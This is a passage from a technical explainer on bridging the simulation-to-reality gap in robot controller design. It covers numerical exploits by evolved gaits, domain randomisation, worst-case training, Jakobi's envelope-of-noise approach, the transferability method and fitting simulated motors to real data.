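| 20 slightly different starts | 5.0 m (4.9–5.1) | 2.1 m (0.6–4.7) |
| The same 20 starts, half the time step | 3.1 m (3.0–3.2) | 2.2 m (0.5–4.6) |
| Ten held-out courses | 4.8 m | 2.0 m |
| Second simulator, 20 starts | 1.8 m | 2.1 m |
| Real robot, 20 trials | 1.2 m | 1.9 m |

Halving the time step reduces the distance both gaits cover, so that test doesn't distinguish them, but comparing their distances from the 20 starts does. Gait A covers almost the same distance from every start, but that distance falls from 5.0 to 3.1 metres with the smaller step. Together with the 14 joules of unexplained energy, this points to a numerical exploit.

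Gait B averages about two metres at both time steps, but individual rollouts vary widely. Its original five metres came from one lucky rollout of a chaotic gait. The difference between the averages, 2.1 and 2.2 metres, is well within the uncertainty of 20 rollouts.

A terrain specialist would stay close to five metres with the smaller step, the new solver, the shifted starts and the second simulator, as long as the course stayed the same. On the held-out courses it might manage only 1.5 metres. An engineer who tested only on held-out terrain would therefore choose gait A, which performs worse on the real robot than the other gait in the table.

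Real cases can be less clear. For instance, a gait that exploits a corner-collision bug might score equally well at every time-step size and lose that score only in the second simulator.

### Surprising movements that break no physics

A strange movement is not necessarily an exploit. Lehman and colleagues describe how Antoine Cully's team evolved gaits for a six-legged robot so that it could keep walking after damage. The algorithm looked for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. It found a gait in which no foot ever touched the ground, which the team had thought impossible. The video showed the robot on its back, walking on its elbows.

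In another experiment, researchers disabled a simulated arm's gripper so that it stayed closed. They expected the arm to do little more than push a small box around. Instead, evolved controllers made the arm hit the box in ways that forced the gripper's fingers apart, and the gripper then held the box firmly.

Neither solution broke the laws of physics, though both looked like cheating. The elbow walk should keep its score with a smaller time step or a better contact solver. The forced grasp depends more on details such as how easily the fingers give way, so it would be worth testing on a real gripper.

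A simulator bug can make a task harder, and the controller can find a valid way around it instead of exploiting it. When David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved controllers for a robot arm in a modified simulator, evolution took five times as long as before. They watched the arm and discovered that its main motor did not work. The arm slowly turned its elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, using inertia to turn the whole robot.

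### When a test becomes part of the selection

A test loses value when engineers use it repeatedly to decide which controllers to keep. Suppose 95% of evolutionary runs produce an exploit, and a test catches 90% of exploits while passing every sound gait. If the engineer runs evolution once, there is a 9.5% chance of getting an exploit that passes. If the engineer reruns evolution until a winner passes, which takes about seven runs on average, there is a 66% chance that the passing winner is an exploit. The test is as accurate as before, but the engineer discards every exploit it catches and stops at the first sound gait or undetected exploit.

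If an engineer uses held-out terrain to choose the best of several winners, that terrain also becomes part of the selection. The chosen gait's score on it is then too high, just as the score of the best of the 1,000 equal walkers was.

Lehman and colleagues describe an extreme case involving self-copying computer programs instead of robots. Charles Ofria wanted to prevent mutations that made the programs copy themselves faster, so his system measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

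Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up the programs' copying, and the programs evolved to perform those tasks only some of the time. This let some of them pass the test and copy faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line and removing any program that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

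A test based on known failures can go out of date in a similar way. Shi and colleagues first let their adversary push the robot sideways in only one direction, and trained the controller to withstand those pushes. They then trained a new adversary that could push in both directions. It made the robot fall again, mostly by pushing from the side the first adversary had not used.

Newly generated test scenes are harder to memorise. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) uses many generated scenes for this reason, but warns that even small differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to improve a real robot by raising its simulated score.

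Engineers can also reserve some courses, and ideally a second simulator, for a final test after they finish developing the controller. If the controller fails and they evolve it further, the next version needs a new final test.

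## Training with noise, varied physics and varied terrain

A test can reject an exploit only after the search has found it. Engineers can also vary the simulator's noise, physics or terrain between rollouts during the search, so that a controller that relies on one setting or course scores badly and dies out. This helps only if the variation affects the simulator error that a controller would otherwise exploit.

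### Modelling only what the behaviour needs

*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) proposes that a simulator has to be accurate only in the things that the controller uses. To narrow the reality gap, an engineer can therefore pick a few interactions that are enough for the task, model them roughly, and make everything else unreliable, rather than model everything that might affect the robot as accurately as possible.

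Jakobi called the chosen interactions the base set. They might include how the wheels respond to motor commands and how a distance sensor responds to a wall. The rest of the simulation consists of "implementation aspects", which exist only because the program needs some value. For instance, if a real sensor returns anything from 0 to 13 when it faces a wall, the program has to pick a number in that range, and a controller could come to depend on how the program picks it.

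He argued that a controller will work on the real robot if it meets two conditions:

- It is *base set exclusive*, which means that it depends on nothing outside the base set.
- It is *base set robust*, which means that it tolerates the differences between the modelled base set and the real one.

To evolve such controllers, the program averages each candidate's score over several rollouts. Between rollouts it changes the implementation aspects drastically and the base set slightly. A controller that relies on an implementation aspect does well in some rollouts and badly in others, so it scores lower on average than one that ignores that aspect. Jakobi counted a transfer as successful if the robot reliably did the task, even if it moved differently than in simulation.

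The level of noise also has to change from one rollout to the next, because a controller can evolve to rely on a constant level just as it can on any other fixed feature of a simulator. It might, for example, depend on random jolts to free it from a corner. In experiments in 1995, Nick Jakobi and two colleagues added more noise than the real robot experienced, at the same level every time. Some controllers evolved to use the extra noise and then failed on the robot.

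### A maze with no junction

Jakobi first tried the method on the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across. The robot had to drive down the stem of a T-shaped maze, pass a lamp on one side, and turn towards that side at the junction.

When the robot reached the end of the first corridor, the program moved it to the middle of a second one, facing the wall, instead of simulating the junction. The main inaccuracy was that the second corridor had a wall where the opening behind the robot should have been, so the program made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall high in some rollouts, low in others and random in the rest. It also varied the robot's starting angle, the length of the first corridor and the width of the corridors, which ranged from 13 to 23 centimetres. For robustness, it slightly changed the wheel speeds and the response of the infrared sensors.

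The search covered the equivalent of 17 months of robot time in about four hours. One evolved controller then made 60 trips through real mazes with corridors 11, 18 and 23 centimetres wide, and it turned the correct way every time. The narrowest corridors were two centimetres narrower than any in the simulation.

A harder test used a camera robot hanging from a motorised frame, which had to approach a white triangle rather than a white square. Controllers earlier researchers had evolved on the physical robot were about 80% reliable in certain lighting and failed completely under a set of flashing lamps. Jakobi modelled only one fact about vision under the lamps, which was that the black walls gave brightness values up to 13 on a scale from 0 to 15, and the white shapes gave 14 or 15. The simulation varied how the values changed within those ranges from one rollout to the next, and let pixels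 that showed the floor or ceiling take any value. Under the flashing lamps, the evolved controller reached the triangle in 195 of 200 trials.

Both results come from a single controller, so they show how reliable that controller was but not how often the method produces a reliable one. The method's main limit is that extra variation makes the task harder, and with too much of it no fit controller evolves. The second experiment ran into this limit. Repeated runs with the type of neural network used in the earlier work produced no reliable controller, and Jakobi had to switch to another type.

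### Walking in false physics

In *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998), Jakobi extended the approach to a robot with eight legs and 16 motors. It is hard to calculate what happens when legs collide or the belly drags along the floor, but a robot that walks well avoids both. He therefore modelled good walking fairly accurately and used deliberately false physics for the rest.

The program calculated the speed of each side of the robot by adding up the backward strokes of its four legs and subtracting the forward ones. It multiplied each stroke by a weight between 0 and 1, which was larger the lower the foot was. Suppose every stroke has length 0.1, two feet push back with a weight of 0.8, and two swing forward with a weight of 0.2. The side then moves at

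2 · 0.1 · 0.8 − 2 · 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.12

If the feet swinging forward stay as low as the pushing feet, the result is zero. This is physically wrong because a real foot in the air has no effect on the robot's movement. But the best way to exploit the error is to lift the feet high as they swing forward and keep the pushing feet low, which is also how the real robot should walk. Small penalties for tipping over and dragging the belly ruled out most other ways to score.

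Jakobi added no random variation to this simulator. Reliable controllers evolved in nearly every run, and he reports that they made the real robot walk, turn away from obstacles and back off when it hit something. He gives no measurements, because the robot had no sensors to record the positions of its legs. In one early version, a programming bug applied the penalty for instability at random. The controllers still worked on the robot, perhaps because a robot with eight legs rarely tips over.

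He also warned that for many robots, nobody knows in advance which movements good behaviour will involve. A gait that hops or slides, for example, depends on contacts that this simulator left out. *Crossing the Reality Gap* objects more broadly that he described no general method for choosing what to randomise or how. Engineers therefore need many experiments and a lot of fine-tuning, the work automatic search was supposed to save them. The problem is especially hard for legged robots.

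### Averaging over many courses

Randomly varied terrain makes a controller's fitness score depend partly on luck, because a weak controller on an easy course can outscore a better one on a hard course. In the simulated test BipedalWalkerHardcore, a two-legged robot crosses randomly generated terrain, and a controller passes if it averages at least 300 points over 100 attempts. In 2017, an evolution strategy that scored each candidate on one random course produced controllers that averaged only 220 to 230 points.

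When the fitness was instead the average score over 16 random courses, the search produced a controller that scored more than 300. This averaging cuts the spread in scores due to luck to a quarter, but each candidate needs 16 times as many rollouts.

A controller can still have a high average score despite a rare failure. A controller that scores 320 on 15 courses and 20 on the sixteenth averages 301, so it beats one that scores 300 on all 16.

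Changing the task can also create new loopholes. A simulated version of the Minitaur, a four-legged robot, had evolved only to walk and sometimes dropped a toy duck placed on its back. Evolving the gait with a load in place might make it steadier. But when CMA-ES evolved a controller to carry a ball instead of the duck, the robot let the ball slide into a hole in its body meant for the legs and carried it across the floor there. Like Sims's falling towers, this broke no physical law. With a smaller ball, CMA-ES found a controller that balanced the load and could also carry the duck.

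### Average case and worst case

Domain randomisation applies the same averaging to physics. Before a rollout, the program draws new values for such things as mass, friction and delay. With *J*(*θ*, *ξ*) as before for the expected score of controller *θ* under setting *ξ*, the search looks for

max over *θ* of E[*J*(*θ*, *ξ*)]

where E averages over a distribution that the engineer chooses. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) points out that this lets engineers build in what they know about the likely differences from reality. If they find friction hard to measure, for instance, they can give it a wide range.

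Worst-case training replaces the average with the minimum:

max over *θ* of min over *ξ* of *J*(*θ*, *ξ*)

Suppose a fast gait covers six metres on nine floors out of ten but only one metre on the tenth, which is slippery, while a steady gait covers four metres on all ten. Domain randomisation selects the fast gait because its average is higher, at 5.5 metres. Worst-case training selects the steady gait because its shortest distance is four metres rather than one.

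According to *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022), relying on average performance across the training conditions is acceptable if engineers know, or can check, that this performance carries over to the real environment. Otherwise, it can be unacceptable when safety depends on performing well in conditions that have little effect on the average.

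Worst-case training takes a lot of computation, because the program has to search for the worst setting for each controller it tries. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) notes that many methods only approximate this search. The resulting controllers also tend to be too cautious, according to *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2019). If the range of settings includes a floor so slippery that no gait works, every controller's minimum score is near zero, and the scores don't separate good controllers from bad ones. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes a partial remedy, which is to draw worst cases only from a restricted set of plausible models.

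According to *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using a wider distribution in domain randomisation covers larger errors in the simulator, but it makes learning harder and may produce more conservative controllers.

### Ranges for a real quadruped

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, used reinforcement learning in simulation to train controllers for a physical Minitaur robot. They took the robot apart to weigh and measure it, then varied the simulator's physical parameters during training. They set most of the ranges according to how uncertain they still were about each parameter.

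| Parameter | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 80–120% | Known from weighing the parts |
| Inertia | 50–150% | Rough estimate that assumes uniform density |
| Motor strength | 80–120% | Wear over time |
| Time between commands | 3–20 ms | Irregular timing of the onboard computer |
| Delay | 0–40 ms | Typically 15–19 ms on the robot |
| Battery voltage | 14.0–16.8 V | State of charge |
| Foot friction | 0.5–1.25 | Typical values for rubber feet on carpet |

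They also varied motor friction and sensor errors, and pushed the simulated robot at random.

To find out what helped, Tan and colleagues trained 100 controllers under each of several conditions and ran the best three from each on the robot, three times per controller. Controllers trained with random pushes still did badly on the robot until the team gave the simulator a better motor model and realistic delays.

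With the improved simulator, randomisation narrowed the gap further. The best results came from combining randomisation with a controller that received only the robot's tilt in two directions and how fast each tilt was changing. In all nine runs, the robot trotted more than three metres without falling.

Across a range of simulated test conditions, controllers trained with randomisation had less variable scores but a lower average. The lower average seems odd, since domain randomisation is supposed to maximise it. One possible reason is that the tests changed one parameter at a time, whereas training had changed them all together. Tan and colleagues conclude that engineers should randomise only when necessary.

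### A robot that did not need it

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained controllers for the Laikago, another four-legged robot, without varying the physics at all. The robot could trot and pace as soon as they loaded the controllers.

Other researchers had varied the physics for the same model of robot and still had to adapt their controllers on the hardware. Xie and colleagues traced the difference to two design choices. The earlier controllers received no estimate of the body's velocity, and their motors held each joint stiffly in position. When Xie's team copied either choice, the controllers failed on the robot, even when trained with randomisation. In this setting, randomisation was neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer to the robot.

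It could also do harm. The table gives the largest disturbances that simulated pacing controllers without a velocity estimate could survive for ten seconds, averaged over three controllers.

| Disturbance | Without randomisation | With randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 12 ms | 38 ms |
| Extra mass | 18 kg | 9 kg |
| Sideways push | 22 N | 13 N |

Controllers trained with randomisation tolerated three times as much delay as those trained without it, but only half as much extra mass, even though their training had included variations in mass. The real robot's delay was under 4 milliseconds, so tolerating more delay did not help. Randomisation also lowered the top speed of the trotting controllers with the better design from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second, both in simulation and on the robot.

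Varying only the delay, by up to 20 milliseconds, worked much better. It raised the delay a controller could handle from 17 to 32 milliseconds, again in both places. This would help on a robot with slow electronics, such as the Minitaur.

Xie and colleagues expect a larger reality gap for running and jumping. Their controllers also only corrected a reference gait that the researchers had specified, which probably left less room for strange movements than an evolutionary search from scratch would.

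### Choosing what to vary

The two quadruped studies partly answer the objection that nobody knows what to randomise. An engineer can change one parameter at a time in simulation, note where the controller fails, and compare that limit with the plausible range of the real value. The Laikago's controllers tolerated a delay of 17 milliseconds, and the actual delay was less than 4, so delay could stay fixed during training. If the real value might lie beyond the limit, the engineer can model the parameter more accurately or vary it during training.

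*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes automatic domain randomisation, in which a computer widens the ranges as the controller improves. OpenAI used it in 2019 to train a controller for a physical robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. The method shows how much variation a controller can handle, but not whether the real robot lies within the ranges, and someone still has to choose which parameters to vary.

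Scores in simulation are a poor guide to choosing what to randomise. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), controllers scored about the same in simulation with or without randomisation in training. Randomising the motors' control settings had no clear benefit on the real robot. The researchers preferred to vary a few parameters widely because this left fewer ranges to tune.

Most choices in recent work are still specific to one robot. The *HuMBLE* (2026) project, for example, randomised joint friction for the humanoid Atlas R1 because the linkage in its ankles tended to stick. Ranges for ground friction also differ widely. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) uses 0.7 to 1.3 for a small two-legged robot, *SSR* (2026) uses 0.2 to 1.25 for a humanoid, and the *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) uses 0.3 to 1.6 for static friction.

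Other ranges have barely changed since 2018. *RPL* (2026) trained its humanoid with friction from 0.5 to 1.25, the same range used for the Minitaur, and *Unleashing the Agility of Wheeled-Legged Robots for High-Dynamic Reflexive Obstacle Evasion* (2026) varied inertia from 50% to 150%, as Tan's team did. These may be sensible values or just conventions. The Minitaur's friction range was based on rubber feet on carpet, so there is no reason to expect it to suit a different robot on a different floor.

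Accurate motor models still matter. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) trained a controller for a four-legged robot with varied friction, mass and terrain, but the controller had serious trouble on the hardware until the researchers added a learned model of the motors. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) adapts controllers with data from the real robot instead of relying on fixed ranges of variation.

All of these recent projects used reinforcement learning, which can spread the variation over many simulated robots at once. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* trained one controller on 4,096 of them in parallel. An evolutionary algorithm has to compare separate candidates, so each candidate needs several rollouts of its own.

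### Varying the ground

Evolution takes less computation if every candidate in a generation gets the same random terrain, which changes for the next generation. No candidate then wins because it had an easier course, and a gait that suits one course is soon tested on another. Sanders (2000), in *Evolving Locomotion Controllers for Virtual Creatures*, did this with a simulated worm made of masses and springs. He evolved controllers ten times on flat ground and ten times on ground with small random bumps, for 100 generations each. Fitness depended mainly on speed, and the table gives the median fitness of the best controllers.

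| | Tested on flat ground | Tested on varied ground |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved on flat ground | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Evolved on varied ground | 9.7 | 9.0 |

Simulated worms evolved on flat ground developed a "skating" gait, with the body pressed low or flat against the surface, while those evolved on varied ground arched their bodies. The controllers evolved on flat ground lost about half their fitness on bumpy ground, while those evolved on varied ground lost only 7% compared with flat ground.

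More surprisingly, the controllers evolved on varied ground also had the higher median on flat ground. Sanders suggests that poor gaits tend to rely on only a few springs, so bumps soon eliminate them and the search is less likely to get stuck. The advantage is uncertain, because one run evolved on flat ground did so well that the controllers evolved on flat ground had the higher mean there.

Current projects often mix several kinds of ground. *Push the Limit* (2026) trained a humanoid to sprint on terrain that was half rough ground, with bumps of up to 3.5 centimetres, and half waves and slopes. The terrain became more difficult during training. *HuMBLE* also added rough terrain, which exposed the controllers to more ankle angles and harder impacts, but it started training on flat ground so that the robot could first learn the style of the human movements it was copying.

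Random terrain may rarely contain the shapes that trouble a particular controller. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues also trained controllers on the difficult courses that their quality-diversity algorithm had evolved. Each course combined eight smooth mounds or hollows, up to 25 centimetres high or deep, and 64 numbers described their positions, shapes and sizes.

They took an existing controller for Cassie, a two-legged robot, and continued its training in three ways. One version trained only on hand-made terrain, such as stairs and slopes. The second trained on half hand-made terrain and half "hard random" terrain, which has mounds and hollows of the maximum size in random places. The third trained on half hand-made and half evolved terrain. They did the same for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, with its own collection of courses. The table gives the controllers' success rates on terrain they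 had not trained on.

| Robot and test terrain | Hand-made only | With hard random | With evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassie, hand-made | 99.7% | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| Cassie, hard random | 92.8% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Cassie, evolved | 74.3% | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| ANYmal, hand-made | 97.1% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| ANYmal, hard random | 86.5% | 95.4% | 97.6% |
| ANYmal, evolved | 59.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% |

The evolved test courses came from the same collection as the training courses, so the two may have been similar. The results on hard random terrain are therefore better evidence that the controllers had learned something general, and on that terrain, training on evolved courses beat training on random ones by only one or two percentage points. Even on the evolved test courses, training on hard random terrain gave ANYmal most of the improvement, raising its success rate from 59.8% to 87.6%. Random courses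 are also much easier to make.

A rollout counted as a success if the robot's body hit nothing, so a robot that stopped in front of an obstacle would have passed. The average reward also rose, and it depended partly on following the speed commands, so the controllers did not simply learn to stand still. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues caution that their generator can produce courses that are unrealistic or impossible to cross. All tests were in simulation.

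### Errors that every version shares

Varied terrain does not stop a robot from exploiting a faulty contact, and varied physics may not either.

In the earlier example of a one-kilogram body hitting a stiff floor, the contact spring could add as much as ten times the body's energy, a factor given by *kh*²/*m*. Varying the mass by 20% either way keeps this factor between 8.3 and 12.5, so the exploit works in every rollout. Varying the stiffness between 1,000 and 100,000 newtons per metre moves the factor between 0.1 and 10, which makes the exploit unreliable.

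How the program draws the stiffness also matters. If every value in that range is equally likely, 91% of the rollouts have a stiffness above 10,000, where the spring can still at least double the body's energy. If the program draws values evenly on a logarithmic scale, only half of the rollouts have a stiffness above 10,000.

Even training under varied conditions may not be enough if controllers are scored by their average distance. A robot that bounces ten metres in half its rollouts and covers nothing in the others averages five metres, which beats a sound gait that always covers four. Scoring each controller by its worst result would favour the sound gait, provided the range of conditions includes one where the bounce fails.

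Few projects vary the contact model itself, but *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) randomised the softness of contacts, the size of the feet and the shapes that the simulator uses to detect collisions, along with more usual parameters such as friction and mass. This could disrupt a gait that depends on one exact contact, though a bug in the collision code would remain in every version of the simulation.

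Lei and colleagues found that their humanoid controllers often failed when moved from one simulator to another. They argue that a controller inherits the assumptions of the simulator it was trained in, and that varying the simulator's parameters leaves those assumptions in place. They therefore trained a controller in several simulators at once. In tests across simulators, it followed the intended movements much more closely than controllers trained in only one. An exploit that works in only one simulator would earn less reward under this method, because it would fail in the others. But if every simulator models a flexible leg as rigid, a gait that needs a rigid leg will still score well in all of them.

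## Using real trials to correct or limit the simulator

A trial on the real robot can reveal even an error that every version of a simulator shares. Real trials are slow, so an engineer can usually run only a few. The results can help steer the search away from gaits that the simulator gets wrong, or help make the simulator more accurate.

### Two maps of the same robot

The two-number walker from the first section provides an unusually complete picture of a reality gap. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Jean-Baptiste Mouret, Sylvain Koos and Stéphane Doncieux evolved its gaits in the Bullet simulator. Fitness was the distance covered in ten seconds. The angle of each motor followed

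*α*(*t*) = 75° · [±*p*₁ − *p*₂ · sin(2π*t* − *φ*)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two evolved numbers. The first shifts the middle of the swing, in opposite directions for the two diagonal pairs of legs, and the second sets the size of the swing. The fixed delay *φ* makes each lower joint follow the upper one by a quarter of a cycle.

The researchers ran evolution ten times and tested the best gait from each run on the robot. These gaits covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in simulation, with a standard deviation of 55, but only 411 millimetres on the robot, with a standard deviation of 425. Some probably worked quite well on the robot, while others hardly moved it.

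The researchers had only two numbers to vary, so they could map nearly the whole fitness landscape. They ran 5,500 trials in simulation and 5,500 on the robot, and interpolated between them. The robot trials took more than 15 hours of walking.

The simulated map had four main peaks. The real map was noisier but seemed to have only one important peak, and the high-scoring areas of the two maps overlapped only in one small zone. One corner of the simulated map had a false peak, where gaits scored highly in simulation but did very badly on the robot.

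Within the overlap, however, many gaits covered more than 900 millimetres both in simulation and on the robot, about as far as hand-tuned gaits. The simulated and real movements also looked alike. Mouret and colleagues conclude that the simulator is accurate in at least that part of the map. They attribute the errors elsewhere mainly to slipping feet, which the contact model handles poorly, and to gaits that keep the robot off balance, where small inaccuracies matter more.

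### Learning where the simulator fails

Running 5,500 trials for every new robot is impractical, so the transferability approach uses a few real trials to learn which gaits the simulator predicts badly, and selects against those gaits during evolution.

In the quadruped experiment, the algorithm evolved 40 gaits for 200 generations. For each gait, the simulator recorded the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and its final heading. Every 20 generations, the researchers ran one gait on the real robot, choosing the one that differed most from the rest of the population. A motion-capture system recorded the robot's path, and the mismatch *D* was the sum of the squared distances between the simulated and real positions along the path.

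To predict the mismatch of an untested gait, the program averaged the measured mismatches and gave more weight to gaits that had behaved similarly in simulation. In its usual form, this method, called inverse distance weighting, is

*D̂*(*x*) = Σ (*D*ᵢ / *d*ᵢ²) / Σ (1 / *d*ᵢ²)

where *d*ᵢ is the difference in simulated behaviour between gait *x* and tested gait *i*. Suppose one tested gait had a mismatch of 800 and another had 50. A new gait that is three times as far from the second as from the first gets a prediction of 725.

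Selection then used both the simulated distance and the predicted mismatch. The table gives an invented example.

| Gait | Simulated distance | Predicted mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,300 mm | 700 |
| B | 1,190 mm | 50 |
| C | 1,100 mm | 200 |

Gait B is better than C on both measures, so C is likely to die out. Neither A nor B is better than the other on both measures, so the algorithm keeps A and B. At the end, it returns the gait that travels farthest in simulation among those that meet a transferability threshold set by the engineer. Here that would probably be B.

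The program could instead have used the trials to predict directly how far the robot would travel in reality. Mouret and colleagues argue that this is harder, because the prediction would have to capture how the legs, motors and floor produce movement. A large mismatch between simulation and reality may be much easier to detect. In many simulators, for example, robots bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, so a high average body position is suspicious.

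Inverse distance weighting can't predict a larger mismatch between simulation and reality than the trials have already measured. After one trial, it predicts the same mismatch for every gait. It therefore can't detect an exploit until a trial has exposed a similar one, which is a good reason to test unusual gaits.

### Results with about ten trials

The researchers compared the approach with four other treatments and ran each at least ten times. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) gives the distance for the transferability approach.

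| Treatment | Use of the robot | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution in simulation | Final test only | 411 mm |
| Evolution in simulation, then local search | Ten steps of small adjustments | Better than simulation alone, but far below transferability |
| Evolution on the robot | Four gaits for five generations, or 20 trials | Below transferability |
| Learned model of real fitness | About ten trials | Better than simulation alone, but not significantly better than evolution on the robot |
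| Transferability approach | About ten trials | 1,090 mm |

The transferability approach found gaits that covered 1,190 millimetres in simulation, about 100 less than gaits evolved only in simulation. On the robot, they covered nearly 700 millimetres more than the simulation-only gaits.

Both maps contained gaits that covered about 1,500 millimetres, so the approach did not find the best gait in either. Mouret and colleagues expected this because the best simulated gaits often rely on unrealistic effects, and the best real gaits are probably too finely tuned for the simulator to predict well. The approach gives up both to find a gait that works about equally well in simulation and on the robot.

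The predicted mismatch is also an estimate, so selection can favour gaits whose mismatch is underestimated, just as it favours gaits whose distance the simulator overestimates. Only 100 millimetres were lost on the robot, so this error was evidently small here, but it might be larger for a neural network with thousands of weights.

### When no good gait can be simulated

The approach assumes that some good gaits lie where the simulator is accurate. The two maps confirm this for one robot and one very simple controller. Every joint swung exactly once a second, so evolution could not produce a rapid twitch. With a more flexible controller, evolution might find many more false peaks, and ten trials might not be enough to identify them.

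The assumption fails if the task depends on physics that the simulator gets wrong. Suppose a robot has to slide across ice, but the simulator models sliding badly. Every useful gait would then have a large mismatch, while a robot that stands still would match its simulation perfectly.

Soft robots are especially hard to simulate. In *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation*, Howison, Hauser and colleagues (2020) consider transferability methods useful because these methods make the most of existing simulators, but note that they still can't find designs the simulator can't represent accurately.

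Before evolving controllers, an engineer can test a hand-written gait on the robot and in the simulator. If the gait works on the robot and the simulator reproduces its movement, there is at least one good gait that the simulator models accurately. This partly checks the assumption that evolution can find such gaits. If the simulator gets the gait badly wrong, it probably needs correcting first.

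How the program measures the mismatch between simulation and reality also matters. If a gait covers the predicted distance but drifts to the left, the mismatch is large when the program compares paths and small when it compares distances. Jakobi, who relied on noise instead, would have accepted the drifting gait if it did the task reliably.

### Many environments in place of the robot

The same method can help when a controller has to work in many environments. Testing every candidate in all of them takes too much computation, just as testing every candidate on a robot takes too much time. In *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Pinville, Koos and colleagues (2011) therefore tested every candidate in one environment and only a few in many.

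A simulated wheeled robot received two signals, one after the other, and then drove through a T-shaped maze. It had to turn left after the signals A and X, and right after any other pair. The maze's size and the robot's starting position and direction varied, which gave 180 environments for use during evolution.

In each generation, the program ran 200 candidates in a single environment. It then picked one that did well there but behaved differently from those it had already tested more widely, and ran that candidate in all 180 environments. From these results, it predicted how well the other candidates would generalise, again using inverse distance weighting. Selection favoured high fitness in the single environment, good predicted generalisation and unusual behaviour.

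Over 10,000 generations, this took 2 million evaluations in the single environment and 1.8 million in the full set. The other methods had about the same total budget. A run succeeded if its best controller solved at least 150 of the 180 environments.

| Environments used to score each candidate | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|
| One, always the same | 0 |
| All 180 | 1 |
| Ten, chosen once at random | 6 |
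| Ten, chosen afresh each generation | 12 |
| One, plus predicted generalisation | 14 |

Controllers evolved in one fixed environment typically solved only 3 of the 180 environments. Using all 180 every time also worked badly, because the budget then allowed only about 110 generations. The difference between 12 and 14 successful runs is too small to mean much, but the prediction method succeeded with about a third as many evaluations as the closest competing method.

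Evolving controllers with predicted generalisation had a clearer advantage in a harder task, in which a robot had to collect four balls. Pinville and colleagues tested the final controllers in a larger arena with new starting positions and directions. Controllers evolved with predicted generalisation collected a median of 2.63 balls in the environments used during evolution and 2.23 in the new tests. For controllers evolved with fresh random environments, the median fell from 2.13 to 0.74.

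The simulator was two-dimensional and had no friction or slipping, so these results concern new surroundings, not errors in the physics.

### A robot that models its own body

Real trials can also improve the simulator. In a 2006 project by Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, a four-legged robot worked out the structure of its own body and used the resulting model as a simulator. *Physical Scaffolding Accelerates the Evolution of Robot Behavior* (Buckingham and Bongard, 2017) describes this as evolving the simulator itself.

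The robot began with a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. A search then produced 15 candidate models of the body that might explain the reading. Next, the program looked for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, and the robot carried it out. If eight models predict a tilt to the left and seven a tilt to the right, one trial can rule out about half of them, but it rules out none if they all predict the same tilt.

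After 16 movements, the program evolved a gait in the most accurate model. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot repeated the process, found that the leg was shorter and evolved a different gait. The process used about 250,000 simulations for the 16 real movements.

The robot had learned how its parts were connected but not exactly how its feet would slip. Gaits evolved in its model generally moved the real robot forwards, while random movements did not. The distances still differed from the predictions, and the researchers thought friction was a likely reason.

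Mouret and colleagues doubt that automatic correction can produce a perfect simulator. A program that adjusts the parts of a rigid-body simulator, for example, is unlikely to discover the laws of fluid motion. But a corrected simulator can be useful without being perfect. Buckingham and Bongard describe a system by Juan Cristóbal Zagal and colleagues that used the difference between real and simulated fitness to adjust both the controller and the simulator. The system found gaits more than twice as fast as one developed by hand.

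### Fitting the motors

Much recent work corrects the simulated motors. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) uses CMA-ES for this, so an evolutionary algorithm improves the simulator instead of exploiting it. The researchers hold the robot in the air, record its joint angles as it moves, and search for simulator settings that minimise

*ℓ* = (1/*k*) Σ |*q*_real − *q*_sim|²

where *q* stands for the joint angles and *k* is the number of recorded moments. The settings are the inertia, damping, friction and angle error of each joint, plus one delay for the whole robot. For a robot with 12 joints, that makes 49 numbers.

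The simulated motion can match the real motion even when the simulator's parameters are wrong. For a single joint, doubling the motor's strength along with the inertia, damping and friction it must overcome produces exactly the same motion. The paper warns of this ambiguity when the search also adjusts the motor's control settings. Motion in the air also gives little information about how the motors behave when they carry the robot's weight.

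Other methods train a small neural network to correct the commands sent to the simulated robot. *ASAP* (2025) takes commands recorded from a real humanoid robot, replays them in simulation, and trains the network to adjust them so that the simulated movement matches the recorded movement. Engineers then train new controllers in the corrected simulator.

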